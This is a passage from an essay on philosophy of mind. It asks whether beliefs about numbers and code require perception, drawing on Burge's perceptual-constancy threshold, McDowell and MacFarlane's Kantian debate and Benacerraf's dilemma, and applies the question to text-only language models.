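# Whether beliefs about mathematics and code require perception

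## What is the perception-based threshold, and why do mathematics and code test it?

Philosophers of mind have long asked what a creature or machine needs in order to have beliefs about a world that exists apart from it. Perception-first theories, an influential family of answers, hold that thought gets its content, directly or indirectly, from perception. On this view, people can think about dolphins and rivers because they, or others from whom they learned, have perceived them. Tyler Burge, a philosopher at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave the most detailed recent account of where representation begins. The perception-based threshold is his claim, in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), that representation starts with perceptual constancy, the capacity to represent a property, such as size, as the same while the stimulation it causes varies.

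Mathematics and computer code are hard to reconcile with the perception-based threshold. Nobody has seen or touched the number 17. The text of a program is visible, but what the program computes (its semantics) is not, and depends on the rules of the programming language. For example, "x + x" and "2 * x" are different strings that yield the same result for every whole number. If people nonetheless have beliefs about numbers and programs, then either perception supplies those beliefs indirectly or such beliefs don't require perception. Which of these is true also determines whether a language model, a computer system trained on text, could have such beliefs without any senses.

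### Representation, objectivity and belief

A representation here means a state that is about something and can be accurate or inaccurate. Beliefs, perceptions and memories are representations. Burge explains in an interview, *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez, 2014), that pains and tickles are not, because they cannot be inaccurate.

Correlation alone is not enough for this. Adams and Maher illustrate the point in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception* with the fossil of a dinosaur's thighbone. The size and shape of the fossil depend on those of the bone, so a paleontologist can infer the bone's dimensions from the fossil. But the fossil cannot misrepresent the bone. If the paleontologist mistakes some of the surrounding rock for fossil and concludes that the animal was enormous, the error is the paleontologist's.

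To represent a subject matter objectively is to represent it as it is independently of whoever represents it. Burge calls the process that produces such representation "objectification". *Critical notice of Tyler Burge Origins of Objectivity* (Coliva, 2012) quotes his definition, which says the resulting state concerns something "beyond idiosyncratic, proximal, or subjective features of the individual". ("Proximal" means at the surface of the body, as light on the retina is; the table that reflected the light is "distal".) The perceiver need not know that it is doing this. Much of Burge's book criticizes earlier philosophers, including Peter Strawson and Gareth Evans, for requiring that a perceiver also grasp the difference between how things seem and how they are. This requirement would exclude infants and nearly all animals.

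Belief requires more than perception does. On Burge's account, as Coliva reports it, the content of a perception resembles a map or sketch drawn from where the perceiver stands, and it always concerns some particular thing in the scene. A belief has propositional content. It can be about spiders in general, such as that they have eight legs, with no spider in view, and it can involve "not" and "if", which nobody perceives. A frog may therefore perceive without believing anything. Schwarz objects in *Review of Tyler Burge* that Burge assumes this demanding picture of belief without arguing for it. The objection seems fair, though the picture is common and suits mathematical beliefs better than it suits most others. The threshold concerns only where representation begins, so a state that meets it may still fail to be a belief for other reasons.

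### Size constancy in numbers

The angle that an object takes up at the eye depends on its size *s* and its distance *d*. For an object seen face-on, the angle is 2 arctan(*s* / 2*d*). A few cases show the difficulty that this makes for vision:

| Height of object | Distance | Angle at the eye |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 5 m | 11.4° |
| 1 m | 10 m | 5.7° |
| 2 m | 10 m | 11.4° |
| 0.5 m | 5 m | 5.7° |

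When a one-meter object moves from 5 to 10 meters away, its image becomes about half as tall, yet an ordinary observer sees an object of the same size, now farther off. The table also shows why this is an achievement, since an angle of 11.4 degrees fits a one-meter object at 5 meters, a two-meter object at 10 meters, a four-meter object at 20 meters, and infinitely many other combinations. Stimulation at the sense organ is never enough to determine what caused it, which Burge calls the underdetermination problem.

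Visual systems get around the problem by combining the angle with other cues, such as cues to distance, and by favoring causes that are normal in the perceiver's surroundings. Burge calls the laws that describe this processing "formation principles". The system conforms to them as planets conform to Kepler's laws. The perceiver does not apply them, even unconsciously, so seeing a distant cow as cow-sized requires no reasoning.

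This capacity is not unique to humans. Adams and Maher cite a summary of research on frogs in which early investigators attributed the animal's feeding response to retinal cells that fire at small dark moving spots, which they nicknamed "bug detectors". Later experiments showed that the response depended on the size of the object rather than the size of its image on the retina. Frogs usually ignored a small image cast by a large, distant object, but responded to a large image cast by a small, nearby one.

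Constancy also allows a distinctive kind of error. Suppose an object 5 meters away takes up 5.7 degrees at the eye, but misleading cues make the visual system treat it as 10 meters away. The observer will see a half-meter object as a one-meter object. The angle at the retina is correct for the object's actual size and distance, but the perception is wrong about the object. To say that the perception has accuracy conditions is to say that it can be right or wrong about the object in this way.

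The output of a single light-sensitive cell rises with the intensity of the light that reaches it. The intensity from a small lamp falls with the square of the distance, so a lamp of 25 units at 5 meters and a lamp of 100 units at 10 meters produce the same output. This resembles the size case, except that the cell has no process that separates the lamp's strength from its distance. Its output depends only on the light reaching its surface. Burge says that such a cell registers information. Saying that the cell "represents" a strong lamp, and is in error whenever the lamp is weak, would explain nothing about the cell that the intensity of the light does not already explain.

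Other senses have constancies too. A listener who walks away from a loudspeaker does not hear the music as being turned down. But Burge does not count smell and taste as perception, because he finds no constancies in them.

### Is constancy the right place for the line?

Burge describes constancies as "necessary and sufficient" for a sensory system to be perceptual, though he is more confident that they are sufficient and offers their necessity as a conjecture. Critics have disputed both claims.

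Adams and Maher deny that constancy is enough for representation. They compare it with shivering, which has the function of indicating that a mammal's core temperature has dropped. Shivering can misfire, as a constancy mechanism can, because a mammal can shiver when its temperature has not dropped. Yet Burge would not say that a shiver represents anything. The remaining difference is that a shiver indicates a state of the body, while size constancy indicates a state of the world outside. As Adams and Maher reconstruct him, Burge takes a system that responds to the distal object and not to the proximal image to be doing something akin to telling reality from appearance, and infers that its states can be accurate or inaccurate. They reject this comparison because a retinal image is as real as a table. It could be a mere appearance only if it already presented things as being a certain way,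 and Burge himself holds that retinal images represent nothing.

Adams and Maher also ask why variation in the stimulus should matter. A sphere has the same outline from every side, and it would be odd if people represented the shape of cubes but not of spheres. The image of a sphere still shrinks with distance, which weakens the example, but they do not claim that it is decisive.

Their more fundamental criticism is that a system answers to a standard of accuracy in its own right only if it can change its behavior when it falls short of that standard, which constancy mechanisms cannot do by themselves. A man who tells himself to shut his mouth can do so, but a window that "should be shut" cannot do anabout being open. They add that healthy mechanisms often deliver less than full constancy. In the example above, the one-meter object would look half as tall at 10 meters if perception matched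 the image, and the same height if it matched the object, but what people see can fall between the two.

Schwarz asks why a sensory state should need constancies to have content. A hand can feel an object as warmer than it is. Biologists describe honey bees as representing places, but Burge must deny that any representation is involved for much of a bee's flight. Schwarz concludes that the requirement holds by stipulation. Two other critics also dispute where Burge draws the line. Olin (2016), in *Burge on Perception and Sensation*, argues that Burge has not secured the distinction between perceiving and merely sensing. Liang (2018), in *Is Perception the Origin of Objectivity?*, argues that perception of the external world is not the most primitive kind of objective representation.

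Burge's defense rests on scientific practice. In *Some Remarks on Perceptual Constancies*, a 2017 colloquium talk at Rutgers University's cognitive science center (RuCCS), he held that the two sides of the divide call for different types of explanation. Vision science explains how accurate perceptions arise and under what conditions illusions do, and scientists cannot state these results without mentioning accuracy. An explanation of shivering need only mention biological function. Burge argues that function and accuracy are different standards, because the job of a perception is "to get something right, not to get something done". For example, a predator detector that gives many false alarms may still serve an animal very well.

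This reply works well against the shivering case but less well against Schwarz, who uses the bees to show that working scientists do not draw the line where Burge does. But the outcome matters less for mathematics than one might expect. Adams and Maher want a stricter requirement than constancy and Schwarz wants a weaker one, but none of them argues that a system without senses meets it. The argument against language models requires only that representation begin somewhere in an organism's sensory interaction with its surroundings, and someone can still hold this after moving the line from sight to smell, or from constancy to self-correction in a perceiving animal.

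### The argument against beliefs in a text-only model

A text-only language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are numerical codes for words or pieces of words, and produces a probability for each token that might come next. A program picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Repeating this produces whole paragraphs, proofs or computer programs. Many current systems also process images, but considering the text-only case avoids a separate dispute about whether systems with a camera feed perceive.

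With such a model in mind, the argument runs as follows.

1. Belief requires objective representation.
2. Objective representation requires perception.
3. A text-only language model does not perceive.
4. So a text-only language model has no beliefs.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Burge's book is about animals and people. The argument applies the book's threshold but does not appear in the book.

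Premise 1 is hard to deny for beliefs about a world independent of the thinker, given what a belief is supposed to be. Premise 3 is easier to dispute. Many differently worded sentences report the same fact, and a model that treats them alike shows something like perceptual constancy. But perception in Burge's sense is a sensory capacity, and its states get their content from causal interaction with the things perceived, either in the individual's own history or in that of its ancestors. Tokens reach a model only after human writers have done the perceiving. A defender of the model might accept this and reply that the model borrows its connection to dolphins from those writers, as a reader who has never been to sea does. If that reply worked, it would work for both dolphins and prime numbers, so mathematics would not be a special case.

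A narrower reply, the mathematical exemption, is that thought about mathematics does not constitutively depend on perception. A constitutive condition is a condition for something to be what it is, as opposed to a cause of it or a stage in its development. Someone who gives this reply accepts premise 1, that beliefs require objective representation, and premise 3, that the model perceives nothing, but rejects premise 2 for some subject matters. The restricted version of premise 2 is that objective representation *of the physical world* requires perception, so the argument shows only that a text-only model has no beliefs about the physical world.

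So the exemption would cover the thought that 17 is prime but not the thought that 17 dolphins are in the bay. Outside a mathematics classroom, most of what people do with numbers is of the second kind.

Premise 2 may be weakest here, because the case for the threshold rested on a problem that perceivers face, which is to recover one object from the varying stimulation it sends out. The number 17 sends out no stimulation. The signs "17", "XVII" and "seventeen" look different and stand for the same number, but the number did not cause any of them in the way that a table causes its image on the retina, and a system that grouped the three signs together might still represent them only as signs. Since constancy does not apply to numbers themselves, it cannot make thought about them possible, unless it does so indirectly, through thought about things that people can see and touch. Burge's question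 in the book was about the representation of ordinary physical things, and he said in the interview with Muñoz-Suárez that beliefs in logic and mathematics get their natures mainly from non-causal relations.

Code is a less clear-cut case than mathematics. A program is abstract in the way a mathematical function is, but it also runs on a physical machine, and people write programs to do things like move files and steer cars. An exemption for arithmetic would not automatically cover beliefs about what programs do or the machines they run on.

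### What models could believe and what human mathematics shows

Whether a language model could have mathematical beliefs is a separate question from whether human mathematics requires us to accept the exemption.

If human thought about numbers does not require perception, then a model's lack of senses is no reason to deny that it thinks about them too. This would not settle whether the model has beliefs about numbers, because it would still have to meet any other conditions for belief. Few people would say that a pocket calculator, which also lacks senses, believes that 17 is prime.

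Children learn to count with fingers and blocks, and they learn numerals by looking at them. This shows that perception is among the causes of human mathematical thought, which no defender of the exemption denies. The dispute is over whether a thought could be about 17 if nothing in the thinker's mind came from the senses, even indirectly. If a perception-first theorist can explain how a finite number of encounters with blocks and fingers yields thoughts about infinitely many primes, the exemption is unnecessary and premise 2 can stand as written. If no such explanation works, premise 2 is false of at least one subject matter, whatever is true of machines.

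## Does Burge's own theory exempt mathematics?

Burge's own theory exempts at least some mathematics. *Origins of Objectivity* is about how individuals come to represent the physical environment, and in its Introduction Burge holds that some mathematical, ethical and psychological representation is conceptually and epistemically independent of empirical representation. By "empirical representation" he means perception and states that depend on perception or other sensory capacities for being what they are. Examples include seeing a dolphin and believing that dolphins are mammals, though the belief depends on perception less directly.

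In the same Introduction, however, Burge holds that perception comes first in development, psychology and evolution. The exemption's scope depends on how these two claims fit together.

Burge's formal principles contain the same restriction to empirical representation. National Tsing Hua University's *Tyler Burge's Main Claims* (2011), a course handout of quotations from his books, includes two of them. Principle (A) is that the natures of many mental states depend constitutively on relations between the individual and a subject matter beyond the individual. It mentions neither perception nor causes. Principle (A′) is about "mental states that empirically represent the physical environment", and Burge adds only here that the relations include causal ones. He could have put the causal requirement into (A) if he thought it held for every subject matter. According to the Internet Encyclopedia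 of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)*, he regards the requirement as necessarily true and knowable a priori, that is, without support from observation. So he allows no exceptions to it, but he states it only for empirical states. John McDowell, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, limits his own account of thought and experience in a similar way.

### What makes a thought about 17 a thought about 17?

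Both principles express Burge's best-known doctrine, anti-individualism, which is the view that the thoughts a person can have depend partly on the person's relations to things outside his or her mind and body. In one of his arguments for it, Burge imagines a woman who knows no chemistry and believes that water is good for plants. He then imagines a second woman, just like the first in every respect that matters to her psychology, who grew up where a different liquid with the same look and taste fills the lakes and nobody has encountered water or theorized about it. Burge concludes that the second woman has no thoughts about water. Since the women differ only in their surroundings, the surroundings must help determine what each is thinking.

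The same experiment is hard to construct for the number 17, because a different liquid can fill the lakes but no change in surroundings can put a different number between 16 and 18. A change of community might still make a difference. If the woman's neighbors used "prime" for every odd number, the belief she expressed by saying "15 is prime" would be true, and it would not be about primes. So a mathematical thought may depend on how other people use words even if it doesn't depend on the thinker's physical surroundings.

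In the interview by Burge and Muñoz-Suárez, Burge names three kinds of relation that can make a thought the thought it is. The first is causal relations to the physical environment. The second is relations to other people, on whom a thinker may rely for a connection to things. The third is "relations of veridicality or successful representation of a subject matter", meaning that the thoughts are true of, or accurate about, what they concern. He calls this third kind "dominant" for beliefs in logic and mathematics, which leaves room for the other two to contribute.

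It may seem backwards that truth could help to determine what a thought is about, since a thought must be about something before it can be true. A small example makes the idea more plausible. Suppose that someone uses an unfamiliar sign, ∘, between whole numbers and takes 2 ∘ 2 to be 4. Three familiar operations give that result:

| Operation | 2 ∘ 2 | 2 ∘ 3 | 3 ∘ 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 4 | 5 | 5 |
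| Multiplication | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Raising to a power | 4 | 8 | 9 |

If the person also takes 2 ∘ 3 and 3 ∘ 2 to be 6, then multiplication is the only one of the three operations that makes all of these thoughts true. That is a good reason to interpret them as thoughts about multiplication, and this interpretation doesn't require any number to have caused anything in the person's mind.

But the example also shows a limit. An operation that matches multiplication up to a trillion and gives zero for anything larger would fit every result the person is likely to reach, so something other than truth over a finite number of cases has to rule it out. Burge might decline to say what does, because he rejects the demand that philosophers explain representation in other terms before a science may use it. He can point to vision science for perception, but an equally advanced science of mathematical thought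 is harder to find.

### A requirement that applies to every subject matter

Burge places one condition on all thought, which he calls principle (B). An individual can have "any representational state" about a subject matter only if that state is associated with some accurate states. The National Tsing Hua University handout gives the full wording, in which the accurate states bear "referential, indicational, and attributional" relations to a suitably related subject matter. For example, in the thought that 17 is prime, one part refers to 17, another indicates the property of being prime, and the whole thought attributes that property to 17.

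The principle allows for error. Someone who wrongly believes that 51 is prime (it is 3 times 17) can still be thinking about 51, provided that some of their related thoughts are right, such as that 51 is odd or comes after 50. Someone who got everything about "51" wrong would not count as thinking about that number. Burge holds a similar view about perception. A hiker who mistakes a stick for a snake still sees the stick, but only if the hiker's visual system represents something correctly, such as that a solid body is lying there.

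Principle (B) is neutral on whether mathematics is exempt, even though it doesn't mention causes or senses. It requires the accurate states to concern a "suitably related" subject matter, and Burge doesn't specify there what counts as suitable. A perception-first theorist could accept (B) and maintain that thoughts about 17 rest on accurate perceptions of groups of things, with groups as the related subject matter. The case that Burge exempts mathematics therefore has to rest on the Introduction and on his remark about veridicality in the interview.

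### How a thinker can pick out the number three

A thought is *de dicto* if it picks out its object only by description, as when someone thinks that the shortest spy in the world is probably lonely without knowing who that is. A thought is *de re* if it picks out its object directly and not only by description, as when a person looks at a ball and thinks "that red sphere is rolling". Burge argued in 1977 that anyone who has *de dicto* beliefs must also have some *de re* beliefs, and that the reverse does not hold. If he is right, no one can think by description alone, and a being whose only thoughts were about mathematics would need some *de re* thoughts too.

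There is also a reason to think that ordinary mathematical talk involves direct reference. Davies, in *Towards a Theory of Singular Thought About Abstract Mathematical Objects*, considers the claim that it is not the case that *e* can be expressed as a fraction (*e* is a constant, about 2.718). Suppose that "*e*" were short for a description, "the limit of (1 + 1/*n*)ⁿ as *n* approaches infinity". The claim would then have two readings:

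- There is such a limit, and it is not a fraction.
- It is not the case that there is such a limit and that it is a fraction.

The second reading would be true even if there were no numbers. But ordinary speakers hear no ambiguity, and take the claim to entail that some number is not a fraction. Davies concludes that "*e*" works as a name and that the thought is direct. A defender of descriptions could answer that people always hear the first reading, so the argument is suggestive but not conclusive.

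Direct thought about numbers is a problem for many theories of reference. Davies reports the standard constraint that a person can have a direct thought about an object only if someone in that person's linguistic community has perceived it. Nobody has perceived *e* or the number three, so on that constraint nobody has direct thoughts about them.

Burge does not adopt this constraint for thought in general. In 2009 he put forward five theses about *de re* states. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents them, the first four concern perception and beliefs based on it, while the fifth is a general definition that also covers non-empirical cases. A state is *de re* with respect to a position in its content if and only if the thinker refers nondescriptively in that position and the reference is backed by a competence to make "non-inferential, immediate, nondiscursive attributions" to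 the object. "Nondiscursive" here means roughly that the thinker does not work out the attribution through a chain of thoughts.

Someone thinking that three is prime could pick out the number by a description, such as "the number of sides of a triangle", but most adults just think of three. They can also judge that three is more than two without deriving it from anything, which is the kind of attribution Burge has in mind. The thought meets the definition as long as this ability belongs to the thinker and is a real competence rather than lucky guessing.

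Burge qualifies the definition in two ways. It covers states that are "autonomously" *de re*, which excludes cases where the thinker relies on someone else's perception for the reference. It also covers states that are "proleptically" *de re*, which means that the thinker purports to refer directly, whether or not there is anything to refer to. The second qualification is useful for mathematics because philosophers disagree about whether numbers exist. If they don't, the thought that three is prime can have the same form but fail to refer.

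The definition is harder to apply to larger numbers. Finding out that 7,919 is prime takes work, such as dividing it by each of the 23 primes up to 83. This doesn't disqualify the thought, since Burge requires only that some attributions be immediate, and anyone who can read the numeral can see that the number is odd and greater than 7,000. But that judgment relies on the digits, and it is debatable whether it is an immediate judgment about the number or an inference from how people write it. Even if a theory secured direct thought about three, it would need further argument to cover 7,919, and more still to cover *e*.

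### Does direct thought about three depend on seeing threes?

The number three may be a poor example of thought that doesn't need the senses, even though the fifth thesis doesn't mention them. When a few dots appear on a screen, people can tell how many there are without counting. Psychologists call this subitizing. Davies gives its limit as three items for human children and many animals, and four for adults. Subitizing also works for sounds. Davies reports that Burge, in his 2007 discussion of *de re* thought, explicitly relies on subitizing as a nonconceptual relation to the numbers within that range.

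If so, Burge's own explanation of how people think directly about three relies on perception. This need not mean that anyone perceives the number itself, since a person who looks at three dots sees the dots, and perhaps sees that there are three, but does not see the number three. The explanation is still close to what a perception-first theorist would want, because the thinker's most direct relation to a number would come from a sensory capacity.

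If subitizing is the foundation for all direct thought about numbers, a being that could not subitize would have no direct thoughts about three, and thus no starting point for descriptions such as "three more than 14". Arithmetic as a whole would then depend on perception, even though nobody can subitize 17. But subitizing might be just one competence that meets the definition, in which case a being that grasped three in some other way could also have direct thoughts about it.

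The difference between Burge's earlier and later definitions favors the second interpretation. In 1977 he counted an attitude as *de re* if the thinker had not completely conceptualized its content. Under that definition, a defender of direct thought about numbers would need to find something nonconceptual in it, and subitizing is an obvious candidate. The 2009 definition requires nondescriptive reference backed by a competence for immediate attribution, but Burge does not say that the competence must be nonconceptual, so understanding might be enough. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also treats the later thesis as general and refers readers to Burge's 2007 and 2009 discussions of non-empirical cases. It would be odd to call these cases non-empirical if all of them depended on seeing or hearing small groups of things.

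Moreover, in the Introduction Burge claims only that *some* mathematical representation is independent of perception. He can therefore allow that people's actual thoughts about very small numbers depend partly on perception, while denying this of other parts of mathematics. But he would then need an account of those other parts that does not begin with one, two and three.

### Must a mathematical thinker also perceive?

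Even where mathematics is independent of empirical representation, it isn't obvious how much follows from that. The term "epistemically independent" concerns what justifies a belief. According to the encyclopedia, Burge regards "2 + 2 = 4" as self-evident, so a person who believes it because they understand it needs no further support, such as observation, other things being equal.

But a belief that needs no evidence from perception can still depend on perception for its content, as an example of Burge's fourth thesis shows. Suppose someone looks at a thing, perceives it as a solid body that can be followed as it moves, and thinks, "If that object exists, it is trackable and integral." Burge holds that the person can know this a priori, because they could not have picked out the object in perception if their perception were wrong about something so basic. Yet they could not have the thought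 without perception, because they refer to "that object" by perceiving it. So exempting mathematics requires the claim that it is conceptually, as well as epistemically, independent of perception.

That claim seems reasonable for pure arithmetic. A prime is a whole number greater than one that can be divided evenly only by one and itself, and this definition doesn't involve color, texture or place. Under Burge's definition of "empirical", a mathematical state whose nature depended on perception would count as empirical representation. So if some mathematical states are entirely independent of empirical representation, as he says, their nature doesn't depend on perception.

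Someone could accept all of this and still insist that anything with such states must also be able to perceive. Perhaps only a mind can do arithmetic, and every mind has to start with perception. One sentence in Burge's book seems to support this: "Perception, representation, and objectivity begin together." If that sentence applies to every possible mind, then nothing that lacks perception represents anything, including numbers. The exemption would then cover only minds that already perceive, not a text-only model.

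The sentence could also be a weaker claim about where representation first appeared. The first creatures to represent anything may have been animals with simple perceptual systems, and later minds may have used capacities of another kind, just as the first vertebrates lived in water but many later ones live on land. Elsewhere in the book Burge writes that "no other empirical representation is more basic" than perception, which is compatible with a non-empirical kind that doesn't rest on perception.

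Burge's claim that perception is primary in development, psychology and evolution has a similar ambiguity. Development and evolution are histories of living things, so perception's primacy in them leaves open what a being with neither childhood nor ancestors would require. "Psychologically primary" is less clear, because any mind could have a psychology. It might mean that in humans and other animals the higher capacities are built on perceptual ones, or that no psychology is possible without perceptual capacities. Its placement beside development and evolution suggests the first reading. So does the reason Burge gave in the interview for why causal relations matter so widely, that "so much of our mental life depends on perception". That is a generalization about people, and even if it had no exceptions, it would not show that every mind requires perception.

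In *Perception: Ground of Empirical Objectivity*, Burge describes perception as a source for more sophisticated types of objectivity that perception itself does not realize. This passage might also favor the stricter view, since mathematical objectivity might well be one of those types. But perception could be a source only in the sense of a cause or an early stage, which is compatible with the exemption.

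On balance, the narrower interpretation of Burge's claims about priority fits better with what he says about mathematics. On the stricter interpretation, mathematical content could be independent of perception, yet nothing without perception could have it, and Burge would need a separate argument for that. The narrower interpretation is still an inference, since he doesn't say in any of these passages that a being without senses could think about numbers.

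### Why the exemption is not enough for belief

Premise 2 of the argument against text-only models is that objective representation requires perception. If this reading of Burge is right, anyone who applies that premise to arithmetic has to defend it on grounds other than his theory.

But the exemption removes only one necessary condition for belief, and none of Burge's principles provides a sufficient one. Principle (B), for example, does not settle whether a pocket calculator represents numbers. The calculator displays "4" after someone enters "2 + 2", and it almost never makes a mistake. But the principle requires accurate *representational* states, and whether the calculator has any is what is in dispute. A correct display is not enough to show that it does, since the person reading the display might be the only one who takes it to be about numbers.

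Because the fifth thesis has the form "if and only if", it gives a sufficient condition for a mental state to be *de re*. But it presupposes that there is a mental state with content, so a calculator's instant response to "3 > 2" doesn't count as an immediate attribution to three unless something else makes it an attribution.

In vision, perceptual constancy separates representing from merely giving the right output. It doesn't apply to numbers, so mathematics needs another way to draw the distinction. The likeliest candidate in Burge's work is understanding, which he takes to be the competence behind knowledge that 2 + 2 = 4. This is plausible, but it mostly moves the problem, because one must then say how understanding a sum differs from reliably producing its answer. Burge has extended his work on relying on other people's word to computer-assisted mathematical proofs, but that work is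 about what justifies belief in the result.

Burge's defense of the distinction between sensing and perceiving suggests a way to approach this question. He asked whether scientists could explain what a system does without mentioning accuracy. They can for a pocket calculator, because they can explain every digit it displays by describing its circuits, including the wrong digits it displays when a part fails. Those digits are wrong by a standard set by the people who built the calculator to add.

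## Can a theory tie empirical thought to the senses and still exempt mathematics?

In *Mind and World* (1994), McDowell, like Burge, ties thought about the physical world to the senses but treats mathematics differently. MacFarlane (2001), in *McDowell's Kantianism*, argues that this combination is unstable, because McDowell's reason for the tie is not specific to physical things. If MacFarlane's argument works against everyone who combines the two views, anyone who exempts mathematics loses a good reason for thinking that even beliefs about dolphins depend on perception.

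### Kant's thesis and McDowell's weaker version

Immanuel Kant held that thinking about an object requires both concepts and intuitions. An intuition, in his sense, presents an object to the mind, and human beings can have intuitions only through their capacity for sensory experience. In his view, someone who used a concept with no relation to any intuition would be playing with representations without thinking about any object.

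MacFarlane uses the name "strong Kantian thesis" for Kant's view that every concept needs some relation to actual or possible sensory experience. A concept can have this relation by shaping experience itself, as *dog* does when someone sees that a dog is barking. It can also get its meaning from a theory that uses such observational concepts, as *quark* does in a theory that connects quarks, which nobody sees, to things people see. The weak Kantian thesis is the same claim restricted to empirical concepts.

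McDowell presents his view as a revival of Kant's, but he defends only the weak thesis, and MacFarlane complains that he never makes the difference explicit. Kant meant his claim to cover mathematics too. He thought people could know geometry without relying on any particular experience, but that geometrical concepts would stand for mere figments if space were not the form of all experience of things outside us.

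### Why McDowell's reason applies to numbers

In *Experiencing the World*, McDowell asks how empirical content is possible, meaning how thoughts can be about reality at all, whether or not they amount to knowledge. In *Mind and World*, he argues against Donald Davidson, who held that the world causes beliefs but that only a belief can be a reason for another belief. McDowell objects that if beliefs could be justified only by other beliefs, they would not be about anything. For him, *dog* is a concept of dogs because Fido's barking, and not merely a belief that Fido is barking, can be someone's reason to think that a dog is barking.

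Davidson thought that sensations cannot justify beliefs because they have no propositional content. McDowell agrees that sensations without content justify nothing, and he calls the contrary view the Myth of the Given. He proposes that experience already involves concepts, so a person can see *that the dog is barking*.

MacFarlane's argument applies the same reasoning to numbers:

1. A thought is about a thing only if how matters stand with that thing can give the thinker a reason to accept the thought.
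2. Dogs and rivers give thinkers such reasons through sensory experience.
3. So concepts of dogs, rivers and other empirical things need a relation to sensory experience, which is the weak Kantian thesis.
4. But the requirement in step 1 is general, so a thought is about 17 only if how matters stand with 17 can give the thinker a reason to accept it.
5. Sensory experience does not supply such reasons in pure mathematics.
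6. So something else supplies them, or thoughts about 17 are about nothing, or the requirement in step 1 is false.

Proofs do not help here, because a proof supports one mathematical belief with others, and McDowell has already said that this kind of support is not enough for thoughts to be about anything. If he drops the requirement of reasons to accommodate mathematics, the weak thesis loses its support. MacFarlane finds it hard to see what could justify keeping the requirement only for empirical thoughts, such as thoughts about dogs.

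He adds that philosophers have already reasoned this way. Frege and Bertrand Russell tried to define mathematical concepts in purely logical terms. David Hilbert and Rudolf Carnap held that axioms give their own terms meaning, so that "point" and "line" mean whatever the axioms of geometry require. Once this seemed to work in mathematics, some philosophers asked why physics should be different. Otto Neurath came to hold that people can compare claims only with other claims. Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) gives a single account of mathematical and empirical content, on which a concept's content consists in the norms for inferring with it, including those that govern its use in reporting observations.

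This history shows that the step from mathematics to physics is tempting, but not that anyone has to take it. A theory that is good enough for thoughts about numbers might leave out something that thoughts about water need. MacFarlane holds that McDowell needs to give some explanation of how mathematical thought answers to its objects, and that until he does, Brandom's view has the advantage of treating all content alike. MacFarlane doesn't claim to have refuted the weak thesis.

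### Four ways out and what they cost

McDowell could follow Kant and ground mathematics in "pure intuition", in which a thinker constructs figures in the imagination and so discovers the form of all possible experience. MacFarlane, drawing on Michael Friedman's work, replies that Kant needed such constructions because the logic of his time could not represent infinite structures. Modern logic can represent them, for example with three statements about a relation "less than": nothing is less than itself; if *a* is less than *b* and *b* is less than *c*, then *a* is less than *c*; and everything is less than something. No finite collection with at least one member can satisfy all three, and one can verify this without drawing anything. Kant's approach also seems to need his doctrine that space and time are forms of human experience and not features of things in themselves. Without that doctrine,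 constructing a triangle in the imagination would only reveal something about human psychology.

MacFarlane concedes that intuition is still somewhat appealing for arithmetic, and refers to Charles Parsons. Page (1990), in *On the Metaphysics of Numbers*, explains Parsons's idea with a language whose only expressions are rows of strokes: /, //, /// and so on. Someone who sees ink on a page as an instance of "///" has an intuition of the expression itself, which is abstract, and the series of such expressions has the same structure as the whole numbers. Page accepts that people have such intuitions but denies that their knowledge of arithmetic can rest on them. One difficulty is that a person can see three strokes and imagine a fourth, but the claim that *every* row can be extended, however long, goes beyond anything a person could see or imagine.

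Willard Van Orman Quine offered an empiricist alternative, on which numbers, like quarks, belong to a total theory that people test against experience as a whole. This would support the strong thesis and leave nothing to exempt. One drawback is that mathematics without a use in science has no content, which Quine accepted for the higher reaches of set theory. Another is that when physicists concluded that space is not Euclidean, they gave up a claim about physical space but no mathematics, since Euclid's theorems still follow from his axioms. MacFarlane quotes Parsons as saying that experience tests the supposition that some part of the world fits a mathematical structure. McDowell also explicitly rejects the argument that led Quine to this view.

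Formalists deny that mathematics has content, either because it is a game with symbols or because it is a by-product of how language works. A formalist has no mathematical beliefs to explain, but must deny that "there are infinitely many primes" is a true claim about anything. More sophisticated formalists, including Hilbert, accept that claims about the symbols themselves have content. But "no proof from these axioms ends in 0 = 1" is about infinitely many possible proofs, so the original question comes up again for proofs.

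McDowell's remaining option is to posit a non-sensory counterpart of perception. The logician Kurt Gödel held that people have something like a perception of sets, because the axioms of set theory "force themselves upon us as being true". If he was right, sets can give thinkers reasons and McDowell can keep his requirement. But nobody has explained how such a faculty could work when sets, like numbers, do not stimulate us. MacFarlane thinks making this faculty philosophically credible would be at least as big a job as the one McDowell took on for ordinary experience.

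McDowell commented on drafts of MacFarlane's paper, but a direct published answer from him is hard to find. He might say that he meant his book as therapy for one worry about experience, not as a general theory of content. MacFarlane anticipates this and replies that the requirement behind that worry, which seems natural, also produces the worry about numbers, so the therapy is incomplete.

McDowell (2011), in *McDowell's reply to Mind and World as transcendental anthropology*, returns to a passage of *Mind and World* that suggests a different response. He wrote there that philosophers might be able to rehabilitate the idea of statements that are true by virtue of their meaning. If "7 + 5 = 12" is such a statement, understanding it might be reason enough to accept it. But the passage doesn't mention numbers, and McDowell would still have to explain how a statement that is true by virtue of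 its meaning can be about the number 7.

### Does the argument reach Burge?

As it stands, the argument doesn't apply to Burge, because he bases his threshold on what vision scientists have to mention to explain perception, not on the requirement that objects give thinkers reasons. A frog can perceive a fly without having a reason to think anything.

An objector might look for another general principle with the same effect, such as Burge's principle (B), which demands a suitable relation to any subject matter. If that relation is partly causal for water, the objector may ask why it should not also be partly causal for the number 17.

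Burge's thought experiment about the two women gives him what MacFarlane says McDowell lacks, a reason to treat empirical thought and mathematics differently. The women's shared understanding of "water" doesn't settle which liquid each is thinking about, so contact with the liquid must settle it. Nothing could take the place of 17 in the same way, so this reason for requiring contact doesn't extend to arithmetic.

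The same example counts against the step from mathematics to physics. If inferences among beliefs fixed all content, the two women would have the same thoughts. Brandom could reply that his norms also cover how people respond to their surroundings, and that the women respond to different liquids. But then he too has given empirical concepts a link to the surroundings that arithmetic seems not to need.

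All of this shows why thoughts about 17 may not need causal contact with 17, but Burge has to explain separately what they need instead.

### Benacerraf's dilemma

Paul Benacerraf raised a related problem about mathematical knowledge almost thirty years before MacFarlane's paper. Benacerraf (1973), in *Mathematical Truth*, begins with two sentences:

- There are at least three large cities older than New York.
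- There are at least three perfect numbers greater than 17.

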